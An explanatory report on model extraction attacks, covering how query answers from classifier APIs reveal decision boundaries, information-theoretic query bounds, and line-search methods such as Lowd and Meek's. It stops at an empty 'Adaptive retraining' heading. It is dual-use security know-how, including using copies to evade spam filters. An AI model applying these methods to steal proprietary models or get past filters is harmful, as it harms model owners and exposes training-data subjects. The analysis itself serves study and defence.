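# Model extraction through queries: how a classifier's answers reveal its decision boundary

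## What is a model extraction attack, and why does it go through the query interface?

A model extraction attack is an attempt to reconstruct a machine-learning model from its outputs on chosen inputs. The attacker cannot inspect the model's internals, so they send it inputs, record the outputs, and use the pairs to build another model that behaves the same way. This report calls the model under attack the target model and the attacker's reconstruction the copy. Other writers call the copy a surrogate, a substitute or a clone.

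The attack became a practical concern when companies began to sell access to their models. Training a good model takes data, labour and computing time, so the owner often keeps it on a server and lets customers use it only through a prediction API. This interface accepts an input over the internet and returns the model's output. Each input is a query, and many services charge for it. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated extraction on Amazon's and BigML's services, using models they had trained in their own accounts to stand in for a victim's. They attributed the problem to a tension between letting people query a model and keeping it confidential.

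### What a classifier computes and what it returns

Most of the research concerns classifiers, models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a lender uses one to decide on loan applications, and suppose it takes only two numbers, the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in thousands of dollars. From these it computes a raw score:

z = 0.1 × income − 0.2 × debt − 2

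This raw score is the logit. The function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns it into the confidence score, here the probability that the applicant will repay. The classifier returns "approve" if the confidence score exceeds 50%, which happens exactly when z is positive, and "decline" otherwise. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 has z = 1 and a confidence score of 73%, so the classifier returns "approve". With the same income and a debt of 20, z is −1 and the confidence score is 27%, so it returns "decline".

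In between, at a debt of 15, z is zero and the answer flips. A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which its answer changes from one class to another. For this lender, it is the straight line income = 20 + 2 × debt. With a hundred features instead of two, the boundary is a hyperplane, a flat surface in a hundred-dimensional space, while a neural network's boundary bends. A classifier with more than two classes computes one logit per class and turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one using softmax, which divides the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials.

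The lender's secret is the model's three parameters, 0.1, −0.2 and −2, which a training algorithm fitted to records of past loans. The lender decides how much of the model's output a customer sees. A hard label gives only the predicted class, so with two classes it is a yes or no. An API can also return the confidence score, or even the logits. In 2016, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence scores along with the label.

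### The attacker's position

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what counts as success. Tramèr and colleagues assume an attacker with black-box access to a target f, who can choose an input x and see only the output f(x). The attacker knows nothing about the training data beyond what the API discloses, and may or may not know the type of model. In some deployments the attacker controls the features directly, as when the lender's form accepts any income and any debt. In others the service computes the features from raw material, as a spam filter does when it counts the words in an email, and the attacker may have to work out how. The attacker's goal is to produce a copy that closely matches f, with as few queries as possible.

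"Closely" needs a yardstick, and Tramèr and colleagues use two. Test error is the share of inputs in a test set, made up of data like the target's training examples, on which copy and target give different labels. Uniform error is the same share among inputs drawn uniformly from the whole space of possible inputs; 10,000 draws gave them stable estimates. One minus either error is the copy's fidelity. (They call it "extraction accuracy", an unlucky name, since a copy can match the target perfectly and be wrong whenever the target is wrong.)

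Test error and uniform error can differ widely, so a fidelity figure means little unless one knows which inputs it was measured on. Suppose an attacker's copy of the lender's model approves whenever income exceeds 30 + debt. Copy and target then have the same cut-off for an applicant with a debt of 10, and for debts between 5 and 15 their cut-offs differ by at most 5,000 dollars of income. If nearly all real applicants have debts in that range, few will fall between the two cut-offs and the test error will be small. But if incomes are drawn uniformly between 0 and 200 and debts uniformly between 0 and 100, the uniform error is 20%, because many of the debts are large and the cut-offs are further apart there.

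### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

Attackers also differ in what they want a copy for. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, separate three goals:

- Accuracy: on real cases, the copy should give the true answer as often as possible, and at least as often as the target does.
- Fidelity: on inputs from some chosen distribution, the copy should give the target's answer as often as possible, right or wrong.
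- Functional equivalence: the copy should give the target's answer on every possible input.

*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference between accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence with a drawing that also fits the lender example. Each past applicant is a point on a graph of income against debt, marked with a dot if they repaid and a cross if they defaulted. The target's boundary is a straight line that puts two dots and two crosses on the wrong side. A copy whose line is tilted so slightly that no point changes sides has perfect fidelity on these applicants, including the same four mistakes. A different line might separate all the dots from all the crosses. A copy with that boundary has perfect accuracy on these applicants but lower fidelity, because it disagrees with the target about four of them. A copy is functionally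 equivalent only if its line coincides with the target's along its whole length. A copy could have both perfect accuracy and perfect fidelity on these applicants only if the target made no mistakes about them.

Whether two models give the same answer depends on what the API returns. Multiplying all three of the lender's parameters by ten leaves the boundary and every hard label unchanged, but it changes the confidence scores. The applicant at 73%, for example, moves to 99.995%. The rescaled model is therefore functionally equivalent to the original for a customer who sees only labels, but not for one who sees scores.

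Recovering the parameters themselves is an even stricter goal, and for many neural networks no query attack can achieve it. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, the bias, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, as does reordering the units. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that inputs and outputs can at best identify the family of networks that compute the same function. An attacker loses little by this, since any network in the family gives the same outputs as the target.

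Functional equivalence can also be impractical to achieve. The same paper describes two-layer networks whose output is zero on all but one in p^k of the input space, where p is the number of values a feature can take and the network has 3k hidden units. Until a query lands in that tiny fraction, the attacker can't distinguish the network from one that always outputs zero, so in the worst case extraction takes on the order of p^k queries. For images with 256 brightness levels per pixel, that is about 17 million queries for k = 3 and about 10^24 for k = 10. These networks were designed to be hard to extract, though, and the theorem doesn't show how well a network trained on ordinary data resists extraction.

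### Why anyone would want a copy

The most obvious motive is money. In 2016 Google's minimum price was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, so an attacker who needed 10,000 queries to copy a model would have spent five dollars and could then have used the copy for free. Tramèr and colleagues also note that some services train a model on data a user uploads and hope to recover the training cost through later prediction fees. A user who extracts the model right after training never pays those fees. Either attacker needs only an accurate model and would prefer one that makes fewer mistakes than the target.

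Other attackers want a copy to practice on. A spammer who has a copy of a spam filter can test thousands of wordings on their own computer, where nobody is watching, and send only the ones that pass. This works to the extent that the copy's boundary matches the real filter's, so the spammer needs fidelity, especially on deliberately altered messages.

A copy can also help an attacker learn about the people in the training data. Membership inference determines whether a person's record was in the training set, and model inversion reconstructs a typical member of a class, such as a recognisable face from a face-recognition model. Both attacks tend to work better when the attacker has the model's parameters. Tramèr and colleagues cut the number of queries in one face-reconstruction attack about twentyfold by extracting the model first. Jagielski and colleagues classify these preparatory uses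 as reconnaissance, as opposed to theft.

### How official taxonomies classify it

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In the current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) classify model extraction (NISTAML.031) as a privacy compromise. They acknowledge that traditional cybersecurity would call this a confidentiality issue, since the secret belongs to a company and concerns a model. They require only that the attacker have query access. They list the attack under predictive AI but write that it also applies to generative models, which include commercial language models.

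MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. Its entry *Extract AI Model* (AML.T0024.002) describes how attackers repeatedly query a model, collect the outputs, and use them as labels to train a separate model offline. The parent category, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, also covers leaks of training data through a model's answers.

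The two catalogues define the attack slightly differently. In NIST's account, the attacker wants information about the model's architecture and parameters, and the first method listed is computing the weights algebraically. MITRE's entry is about obtaining a working copy and mentions only training one. NIST's account, by Vassilev and colleagues, also misstates two points from Jagielski and colleagues. It describes a functionally equivalent model as one with similar performance at the task, which is closer to the accuracy goal than to agreement on every input. It also reports a proof that extracting such a model is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known and most computer scientists expect none. The proof actually shows that it is NP-hard to test whether two networks are functionally equivalent, given their weights, so an attacker may well have an equivalent copy but no efficient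 way to prove it.

### Why the queries are the attack surface

Most of the ways a company can lose a model look like ordinary security failures. An intruder may steal the file that contains the weights, using a stolen password or a badly configured storage account. Someone with access to the hardware may use a side channel, which is a physical trace that a computation leaves behind. Jagielski and colleagues cite an attack that recovered a neural network by measuring the power a microprocessor drew while running it. *SNIFF* (2020) proposes inducing faults in the computation to recover the exact parameters that queries alone cannot supply. These routes can be very effective, but the owner can work on closing each of them with stricter permissions, encryption, shielding or a separate machine. Customers won't notice these changes, because the model will still return the same output for every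 input.

Queries are different because the answers themselves reveal information about the secret model. When the lender's API returns "decline" for an income of 50 and a debt of 20, it delivers a fact about f, which is the service the API provides. The same fact rules out every candidate boundary that would have approved this applicant. The lender can't remove this information from the answer and still tell the customer the decision.

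A service can sometimes sell values of a secret function without revealing the function. A cryptographic service, for example, can encrypt many messages under a single key because its designers chose a function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. A classifier whose outputs looked random would be useless, because similar applicants should mostly get similar decisions. This regularity lets an attacker predict answers they never bought.

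Limiting access to registered customers doesn't help much either, because the attacker may be a customer with a valid account. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* lists legitimate use of the API as one way to gain access to a model, and Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind because they use interfaces "readily available for normal use". The API handles the attacker's queries as it handles anyone else's, and the queries exploit no programming error that could be patched.

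The case of a spam filter qualifies that last claim. In March 2020, NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) listed an extraction attack in the national database of software vulnerabilities. Proofpoint, a security company, sold a filter that wrote numerical spam scores into email headers. By collecting these scores, an attacker could build a copy of the scoring model and use it to write messages that would score well. The entry classifies the weakness as "Incorrect Comparison", a category for faulty program logic, which fits rather badly because the problem was that the filter disclosed more than it needed to.

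Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) rated the severity low and disputed much of the danger. The company wrote that the score was an interim value that the product did not use directly to block spam, and that most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusts its scoring in real time and for each recipient. Customers could stop the filter from adding the header without making it less effective. They could also reject mail to non-existent addresses early, so that no bounce message would carry scores back to an outside sender. Proofpoint updated its spam rules every five minutes, so any copy of the filter would be useful only briefly.

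A service can choose what it returns, to whom, how often, and for how long an answer stays true. NIST also lists query limits and the detection of suspicious queries in its taxonomy, but warns that motivated and well-resourced attackers can get round them. Proofpoint's header was easy to withhold because it was a by-product that most recipients never looked at. The verdict is harder to hide, since anyone with a mailbox behind the filter can send themselves a message and see whether it arrives.

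## How much can a single yes or no reveal?

A test message that gets past the spam filter rules out only the possible filters that would have blocked it. Extraction works by combining many such exclusions.

An attacker starts with a set H of candidate models, for instance every straight-line boundary a lender could draw. After t queries x₁, …, x_t, the candidates still in play are those that agree with the target f on all of them:

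V_t = {h in H : h(x_i) = f(x_i) for i = 1, …, t}

This set is called the version space. Each answer either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. If H contains the target, no answer will remove the target from the version space.

### Measuring an answer in bits

Suppose a simpler lender looks only at a credit score from 1 to 1,024 and approves everyone at or above a secret cut-off. Suppose also that the attacker considers all 1,024 possible cut-offs equally likely. The attacker first asks about a score of 512. "Approve" means the cut-off is 512 or lower, and "decline" means it is 513 or higher, so either answer leaves 512 candidates. The attacker then keeps asking about the middle of the remaining range. Since 1,024 is 2^10, ten queries leave a single candidate.

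One bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely candidates, so an answer that cuts the version space from N candidates to M yields log2(N/M) bits. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, apply the same measure to a whole series of answers and call it identity leakage. In their example, going from 1,000 candidates to 20 leaks log2(50), or about 5.64 bits. The bits from successive answers add up because logarithms turn products into sums, so the ten answers about the cut-off, at one bit each, yield ten bits in total.

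Suppose the attacker opens with a score of 900 instead. The lender approves in 900 of the 1,024 cases, which eliminates only the 124 candidates above 900 and reveals log2(1,024/900), or 0.19 bits. In the other 124 cases the lender declines, which reveals log2(1,024/124), or 3.05 bits. So a single yes or no can reveal much more than one bit if it is the unlikely answer, but it can't on average. Weighting the two outcomes by their probabilities gives 0.53 bits, about half of what a query in the middle yields every time. An attacker who opens at 900 and then goes back to halving will finish in eight queries if the lender declines the first one, and may need eleven if the lender approves it.

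This average is the entropy of the answer. For possible answers with probabilities p₁, …, p_c, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ log2 p₁ + … + p_c log2 p_c)

Entropy measures how unsure the attacker is before seeing the answer. With c possible answers, it is zero when one answer is certain and reaches its maximum, log2(c), when all are equally likely.

To connect the attacker's uncertainty about the answer with what they learn about the model, one needs mutual information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025), which concerns attacks on language models, uses it to define leakage. If Z is what the attacker observes and T is what they want to know, then

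I(Z;T) = E[log2( p(z,t) / (p(z) p(t)) )]

If Z and T are independent, the joint probability p(z,t) equals p(z)p(t), so the logarithm is zero and nothing leaks. The leakage can also be written as H(Z) − H(Z|T), the uncertainty about the observation minus the uncertainty that remains once T is known.

In an extraction attack, T is the model f and Z is its answer f(x). If the target always answers the same input alike, anyone who knew the model would know the answer in advance, so H(Z|T) is zero. (If a service adds randomness to its answers, that term is positive and the attacker learns less.) What remains is

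I(f ; f(x) | earlier answers) = H(f(x) | earlier answers)

On average, the information an attacker gains about the model from an answer equals their uncertainty about that answer before the query. A yes or no yields at most 1 bit, and a hard label from c classes yields at most log2(c) bits. For an image classifier with 1,000 classes, the maximum is just under 10 bits, which the attacker gets only if they thought all 1,000 labels equally likely for the image they submitted.

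### Does every answer leak?

A query leaks nothing if the attacker can already predict the answer, because the answer's entropy is then zero. The simplest case is asking the same question twice. Yet the literature sometimes describes extraction as if every query brought the attacker closer to the model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, presents it as adaptive query design in which each request "reveals additional information about decision boundaries", which is false if taken literally.

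Predictable answers are also common among questions the attacker has never asked. Return to the lender who looks at income and debt, and suppose it has given three answers. It approved an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 and another with an income of 80 and a debt of 20, and it declined one with an income of 50 and a debt of 20. What about an income of 80 and a debt of 10? The attacker doesn't know the lender's parameters, but if they know that the boundary is straight, they know that the raw score z is a weighted sum plus a constant, and for any such score

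z(80, 10) = z(50, 10) + z(80, 20) − z(50, 20)

The right-hand side adds two scores that the attacker knows are positive and subtracts one that is zero or negative. The result must be positive, so the lender will approve, and paying for the answer would waste money.

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out all the inputs that earlier answers settle in this way. For a linear classifier, each answer gives a linear inequality in the unknown parameters, so the version space is a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. An input is certain to get a yes if it equals a weighted sum of the approved inputs minus a weighted sum of the declined ones, where no weight is negative and the weights on the approved inputs total exactly one more than those on the declined inputs. (In the example, all three weights are 1.) The same rule with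 the roles reversed gives the inputs certain to get a no. The region certain to get a yes includes every point between two approved applicants and the whole area behind them as seen from a declined applicant. An attacker can check whether an input is in either region by solving a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly, and skip queries whose answers are already settled.

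Whether an answer reveals anything therefore depends on what the attacker already assumes. Someone who isn't sure that the lender's boundary is straight would learn something from the fourth applicant, because a refusal would rule out a straight boundary, while an approval would be consistent with one.

The survey's statement does hold for a well-chosen query. As long as the version space contains two models that behave differently, they disagree on some input, and the answer for that input will remove at least one of them, but possibly only one. Consider a login page that accepts a single password out of 2^20, or about a million. It is a classifier with one "yes" input, and an attacker who tries a password and gets a "no" has removed one candidate of 1,048,576. That answer provides log2(1,048,576/1,048,575), or about 1.4 millionths of a bit. A "yes" would provide 20 bits, but it is so unlikely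 that a first guess yields only about 20 millionths of a bit on average. An attacker who has tried half of all the passwords without success has gained one bit in total.

### How many queries an attacker needs at least

Counting the possible sequences of answers gives a lower bound on the number of queries. If each answer takes one of c values, q queries can produce at most c^q different sequences. Two candidates that produce the same sequence look identical to the attacker, so to tell N candidates apart in every case the attacker needs c^q to be at least N. Taking logarithms,

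q ≥ log2(N) / log2(c)

This bound also applies to adaptive queries, because the earlier answers determine the next query, so each sequence of answers still leads to only one conclusion. For the credit-score cut-off, the bound is ten queries, and halving achieves it.

For large models the bound can be high. A network with 100,000 32-bit parameters has 2^3,200,000 possible settings. If each setting behaved differently, an attacker who saw only yes or no would need at least 3.2 million queries to identify the right one. The true bound is lower because N should count distinct behaviours, and many settings compute the same function, as when hidden units in a ReLU network are rescaled.

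An attacker who doesn't need an exact copy can also stop early. Five queries about the cut-off leave 32 candidates. If the attacker picks the middle one, their copy disagrees with the lender on at most 16 of the 1,024 scores, so its fidelity is already above 98%. The other five queries yield just as many bits but raise fidelity by at most 1.6 percentage points.

In other cases, the counting bound is far too low. For the login page it is 20 queries, but the attacker may need 1,048,575. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, proves this by imagining an opponent who hasn't yet decided which password is right. The opponent says "no" to every guess and crosses it off a list. Every password still on the list fits all the answers so far, so the attacker can't be certain until only one is left. Twenty queries would be enough only if each answer split the remaining passwords evenly, but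 a "no" to a single password rules out only that one.

Small neural networks can behave like the login page. Jagielski and colleagues use the same argument to prove that some networks take on the order of p^k queries to extract, where k is the number of features the network depends on and p is the number of values each can take. They combine three hidden units into a bump, a function of one feature that is zero outside a narrow interval and peaks in the middle of it. They build one bump for each of the k features, add them up and subtract k − 1. The result is positive only if all k bumps are near their peaks at once, and a final ReLU sets it to zero everywhere else. (As printed, the bumps are half the required height, but doubling them repairs the construction.) Dividing each feature's range into p intervals gives p^k boxes in which the non-zero output could be hidden, and each query rules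 out at most one. Extraction is hard even though the API returns the full logits, because the logit is zero nearly everywhere and the attacker already knows that.

Finding a model can also be much harder than confirming it. An attacker who suspects that the credit-score cut-off is 613 can confirm it with two queries, at 612 and 613, while finding it takes ten. On the login page, confirming the right password takes one query, but finding it may take a million. The teaching dimension is the number of examples that someone who knows the target would need to single it out. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001), a tutorial on how many queries it takes to learn a class of concepts, lists it as one of eight such measures.

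### Extraction as learning with membership queries

In her 1988 paper, Angluin studied how a learning program could use questions to an expert to learn an unknown concept, which she described as a set. In a membership query, the program asks whether a given item belongs to the set, and the expert says yes or no. An attacker who sends inputs to a two-class prediction API and gets hard labels back is in the same position, as Tramèr and colleagues recognised when they considered services that hide their confidence scores. Angluin writes that a membership query "returns one bit of information", but one bit is the size of the answer. The answer provides at most one bit of information on average, and in some of her own examples it provides almost none.

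In active learning, a program chooses which examples to have labelled. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) show formally that any active learner that may invent its own examples is also an extraction attack, with the same number of queries and the same probability of success. Attackers can therefore use decades of existing learning algorithms without modification. These algorithms suit attackers better than their original users, because a prediction API will label any input in the right format, while a human expert may be unable to label an invented example. Angluin, for instance, mentions the difficulty of generating simulated X-rays for a doctor to classify.

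She also studied a stronger kind of question, the equivalence query, in which the learner proposes a complete model and receives either "yes" or a counterexample, an input on which the proposal is wrong. One such query would reveal the login page's password, because if the learner proposes that every password is wrong, the only counterexample is the correct password. In general, a learner can propose the model that gives the majority answer of the version space on each input. Any counterexample then removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so about log2(N) equivalence queries are enough for any finite set of N candidates.

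Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no commercial API that answered equivalence queries, but an attacker can imitate these queries by comparing the copy with the target on random inputs. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none, the attacker stops. Angluin calculates that to be 95% sure the final copy is wrong on at most 1% of inputs like those tested, the attacker needs 369 random queries in place of the first equivalence query. Replacing each later one takes about 69 more than the one before.

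Combining the two kinds of query can work very well when the target has a simple structure. Suppose an application form has 20 boxes to tick, and the lender approves anyone who has ticked all the boxes in at least one of five secret combinations. The attacker starts with a copy that declines everyone. A counterexample is an applicant whom the lender approves but the copy declines. The attacker unticks one of the applicant's boxes at a time and asks the lender again. If the answer is still "approve", the box stays unticked, and if it changes, the attacker ticks it again. The boxes still ticked at the end are one of the secret combinations. The attacker adds it to the copy and looks for the next counterexample. Angluin shows that this takes at most six equivalence queries and 100 membership queries. With random testing in place of the equivalence queries, the attack takes about 3,350 queries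 at the accuracy above.

A copy of the login page that rejects every password will almost certainly pass a random test. By most standards it should, since it is wrong about only one input in a million and so has nearly perfect fidelity on random inputs, but it is useless to anyone who wants to get in. How hard a model is to extract therefore depends on what the attacker wants the copy for. The worst-case theorems about finding a single hidden input, such as this password, mostly concern attackers who need the copy to be right on every input.

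### Why adaptive queries beat random ones

In the credit-score example, each query depended on the answer before it. To measure how much this helps, suppose the cut-off can lie anywhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and let e be the share of the scale on which the copy may be wrong.

An attacker who halves the remaining range with each query reaches an error of e after about log2(1/e) queries. An attacker who queries random points needs on the order of 1/e, because after n queries the gap between the nearest points on either side of the cut-off is on average about 2/n wide. For an error of 0.1%, halving takes about 10 queries and random querying about 1,000. For an error of one in a million, halving takes about 20 and random querying about a million.

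Random queries are inefficient because most of their answers are predictable. An answer is informative only if the query falls between the highest declined score and the lowest approved score so far. After n random queries, the chance that the next one does so is 2/(n + 2), if the cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere. Summed over the first 1,000 queries, these chances mean that only about 13 yield any information on average. Spacing the queries evenly in advance doesn't help much. It still takes on the order of 1/e queries, because the attacker has to cover the whole scale without knowing where the cut-off is.

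The theoretical comparison is similar with d features instead of one. Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that learning a flat boundary takes on the order of d/e random examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, or d × log(1/e) adaptive queries, although searching in many dimensions takes more than repeated halving. The adaptive figure also depends on assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. Without them, Ajarra and Basu point out, adaptive querying may do no better than random querying in the worst case, even for linear classifiers with as few as two features.

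The reason is again that a single exception can hide among many identical answers. Suppose a thousand applicants lie on a circle in the graph of income against debt. A straight line can separate any one of them from all the others, so the lender's boundary might approve everyone or decline only applicant 417. An attacker who can ask only about these thousand people has to check them one by one. An attacker who can make up applicants avoids this problem, provided the API accepts extreme values. Far outside the circle, any such line has large regions on both sides, so a few extreme inputs will soon produce both an approval and a refusal, and the attacker can search between them for the boundary.

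### When the answers are enough but the computation isn't

Even when an attacker has enough information to identify the model, finding it can be impossible in practice. Cryptography relies on this. A few messages and their encrypted versions usually determine a 128-bit key uniquely, but there is no known way to find the key in a feasible time.

The version space has the same problem. The lender's three parameters, at 32 bits each, have 2^96 possible settings, far too many to list. Angluin notes that keeping an explicit list of the remaining candidates, as the majority strategy seems to require, is infeasible in most domains. For linear classifiers the list is unnecessary, because the inequalities describe the whole polyhedron and a linear program can find a point in it. The form with 20 boxes also had enough structure for an efficient method. The set of neural networks that fit the answers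 has no comparably simple description.

Testing two networks for functional equivalence is NP-hard even when both are fully known. Jagielski and colleagues prove this from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. With the numbers 3, 5, 9 and 14 and a total of 17, the answer is yes, since 3 + 14 = 17. A list of a hundred large numbers has about 10^30 subsets, and nobody knows a method that is fast on every list. They turn the list into a network with one input per number, each set to 0 or 1, and only three hidden units. Its output is non-zero only when the selected numbers add up to the total. Deciding whether this network is equivalent to one that always outputs zero therefore means deciding whether such a selection exists.

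Their other result, adapted from a theorem by Das and others, limits attacks that use statistical-query learners, which see only noisy averages over the data and never individual examples. Jagielski and colleagues count stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, as one of these learners. For deep networks with random weights, the number of samples such a learner needs grows exponentially with depth. The obstacle lies in how the learner uses the answers, so a method that examines them individually could in principle avoid it. The result also applies to networks with random weights, which trained networks do not have. Jagielski and colleagues conclude that an efficient attack must either assume something about the target or use its data in another way.

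Choosing the queries can be hard as well. Ajarra and Basu consider an auditor who compares how a model treats members of different groups. They prove that, given a finite list of candidate models and a list of permitted comparisons, it is NP-complete to decide whether some small set of comparisons can distinguish all the candidates. They present this as evidence that their audits protect the model. The protection is limited because the theorem concerns the worst-case list of candidates and the smallest set of comparisons, and an attacker can often make a few more comparisons than the minimum.

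Attackers who target large networks can't list the version space, so they can't compute the entropy of the next answer over it. Instead, they estimate that entropy from the copy they have built so far. *Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) starts from an information-theoretic goal called "Max-Information" extraction. Each model, applied to randomly drawn queries, produces a joint distribution of inputs and labels. The goal is to find the copy and the query distribution that maximise the mutual information between the target's joint distribution and the copy's.

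This quantity compares the outputs of two models, whereas the bits counted above measure how far the version space has shrunk. A high value doesn't guarantee a good copy. If a copy says "yes" whenever the target says "no" and vice versa, its labels determine the target's completely, but its fidelity is zero. Karmakar and Basu's algorithm avoids such copies because it uses a lower bound on the mutual information, which is the entropy of the copy's predictions minus the expected mismatch between copy and target. It searches a public dataset for inputs the copy is unsure about, narrows them to a varied subset, and keeps those on which copy and target seem to differ most. In their experiments, using only hard labels and between about 1,000 and 8,500 queries, the copies reached roughly 60% to 95% of the target's accuracy. However, the copy's uncertainty is an imperfect guide to the attacker's.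 The target's answer would be very informative where the copy is confidently wrong, but an algorithm that looks for unsure predictions is likely to skip those inputs.

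## How does an attacker find a straight boundary from yes/no answers?

Halving found the credit-score cut-off in ten queries because the lender looked at a single number. An attacker can also use halving on a model with many features by testing points along a straight line through the input space. A flat boundary crosses such a line at most once, unless the line lies inside the boundary. So if the target gives different answers at the two ends of a segment, and every answer is true, the segment crosses the boundary exactly once. The attacker can find that crossing by repeated halving, a procedure called a line search. Enough crossings along lines in different directions determine the whole boundary.

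### A boundary from 23 queries

Suppose the target returns yes when 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6 is positive and no otherwise. The attacker knows that the boundary is straight but doesn't know the numbers 3, 2 and −6. They query (0, 0), where the expression equals −6, and get a no. They then query (10, 0) and (0, 10) and get a yes both times, so the boundary must cross the segments from (0, 0) to each of these points.

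On the first segment, the midpoint (5, 0) gets a yes, which puts the crossing between 0 and 5. The next midpoint, (2.5, 0), gets another yes, and (1.25, 0) gets a no. After ten halvings, the attacker knows the crossing lies between 1.992 and 2.002, a range of 10/2^10, or about 0.01. Ten more queries on the other segment put the second crossing between 2.998 and 3.008.

The attacker now writes the unknown boundary as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = T. The midpoints of the two ranges, (1.997, 0) and (0, 3.003), lie on it or very close to it, so

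1.997 × w₁ = T and 3.003 × w₂ = T

Dividing one equation by the other gives w₁/w₂ = 1.504, compared with the true ratio of 3/2. With T set to 6, the copy's score is 3.004x₁ + 1.998x₂ − 6. When x₁ and x₂ are drawn uniformly between 0 and 10, the copy and target disagree on roughly 4 in 100,000 inputs. The gap between their boundaries grows outside this range. At x₁ = 1,000, the target's boundary is at x₂ = −1,497 and the copy's is at about −1,501.

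With d features, the attacker needs d crossings that together fix a single hyperplane, and solves d equations of this kind.

The choice of T = 6 only made the comparison easy, and the attacker had no way of knowing it. Setting T to 12 would have doubled both weights and changed none of the answers. As with the lender's rescaled model, hard labels can't reveal this positive factor, and the attacker would need it only to reproduce the confidence scores. (A negative factor would turn every yes into a no, so one known answer is enough to exclude it.)

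### Lowd and Meek's method

In the example, both weights were positive and both crossings were close by. If x₂ had a negative weight, the attacker would have found no crossing between (0, 0) and (0, 10). Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, describe a version of the search that copes with negative weights, zero weights and distant crossings. They assume that the attacker starts with one input of each class, such as a spam message and a legitimate one. Applied to the same target, with (10, 10) as the yes and (0, 0) as the no, it works like this:

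1. The attacker turns the yes input into the no input one feature at a time. (0, 10) still gets a yes and (0, 0) gets a no, so the second feature made the difference. Its weight must be positive, because the larger value got the yes. Since the scale is free, the attacker sets this weight to 1.
2. They halve the segment between (0, 10) and (0, 0) until they have a no input just short of the boundary, such as (0, 2.998).
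3. They step back from the boundary by exactly 1 along the second feature, to (0, 1.998). On the attacker's scale, this input is now about 1 short of a yes.
4. They measure how far each other feature has to move to make up that shortfall. To do this they keep increasing the distance exponentially until the answer flips, then halve. For the first feature the flip comes at 0.668, so its weight is 1/0.668, or about 1.5.

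The weights are in the ratio 3:2, as before. If the answer flips when a feature goes down instead of up, that feature's weight is negative. If the answer doesn't flip in either direction within some large distance, the attacker sets the weight to zero. The distance needed depends on the smallest non-zero weight, which the attacker has to guess.

### How many queries the search takes

For d features and a tolerance of e, the attacker runs about d line searches of about log2(1/e) queries each, or on the order of d log(1/e) queries in total. At ten halvings per feature, a model with 100 features takes about 1,000 queries. Another 1,000 queries would locate every crossing about a thousand times more precisely.

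No attacker who sends ordinary queries and gets hard labels back can improve on that order in the worst case. *Fast Quantum Algorithms for Learning Linear Threshold Functions* (Krivcenko, Nguyen and de Wolf, 2026) applies the counting bound to straight boundaries. In two dimensions, about 1/e directions are distinguishable at a tolerance of e, and each further dimension multiplies that number by about 1/e. The number of candidates is therefore about 1/e raised to a power that grows in proportion to d, so the bound is on the order of d log(1/e) queries.

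The paper's quantum algorithm uses on the order of log(d/e) queries. Like an ordinary attacker, it uses binary search to find where lines cross the boundary, but it runs the searches in quantum superposition and recovers all the weights together instead of one by one. The target would have to accept superpositions of inputs, which an ordinary web API doesn't do.

Two methods of the same order can still need different numbers of queries. Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that Lowd and Meek's method takes on the order of d log(1/(ae)) queries, where a is the size of the smallest weight relative to the length of the weight vector. A small weight puts the crossing far away. If x₂ had a weight of 0.002 instead of 2, its crossing would be at 3,000 instead of 3, and the attacker would need about ten more doublings to reach it.

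Chandrasekaran and colleagues compared Lowd and Meek's method with a later one by Alabdulmohsin and others, which approximates the version space after each answer and constructs an input that will shrink it quickly. They scaled the weight vectors of copy and target to length 1 and measured the distance between them. On a breast cancer dataset, the version-space method needed 400 queries to bring the distance below 0.0001. Lowd and Meek's method used 940 (the paper also gives 970) and ended at 0.162, an angle of about nine degrees between the two boundaries. On images of handwritten digits, with 64 features, the version-space method reached a distance of at most 0.0001 after 900 queries, while Lowd and Meek's method ended at 0.665, or about 39 degrees, after 1,879. At Amazon's price at the time, the 900 queries cost nine cents.

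The comparison is a little unfair to the older method because, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge, Lowd and Meek did not design it to minimise this distance. The distance is also often not directly related to how many mistakes a copy makes on real data.

These counts leave out the queries needed to find the first yes and the first no. With a straight boundary, extreme inputs will usually supply both. They can fail to when the target returns yes only inside an interval. In that case, even a learner who can invent inputs may need on the order of 1/e queries, as Wang and Dughmi (2026) show in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. For example, a lender who approves only credit scores from 613 to 620 would refuse applicants at both ends of the scale. The attacker would have to find an approved score before they could quickly locate the ends of the interval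 by repeated halving.

### Adaptive retraining

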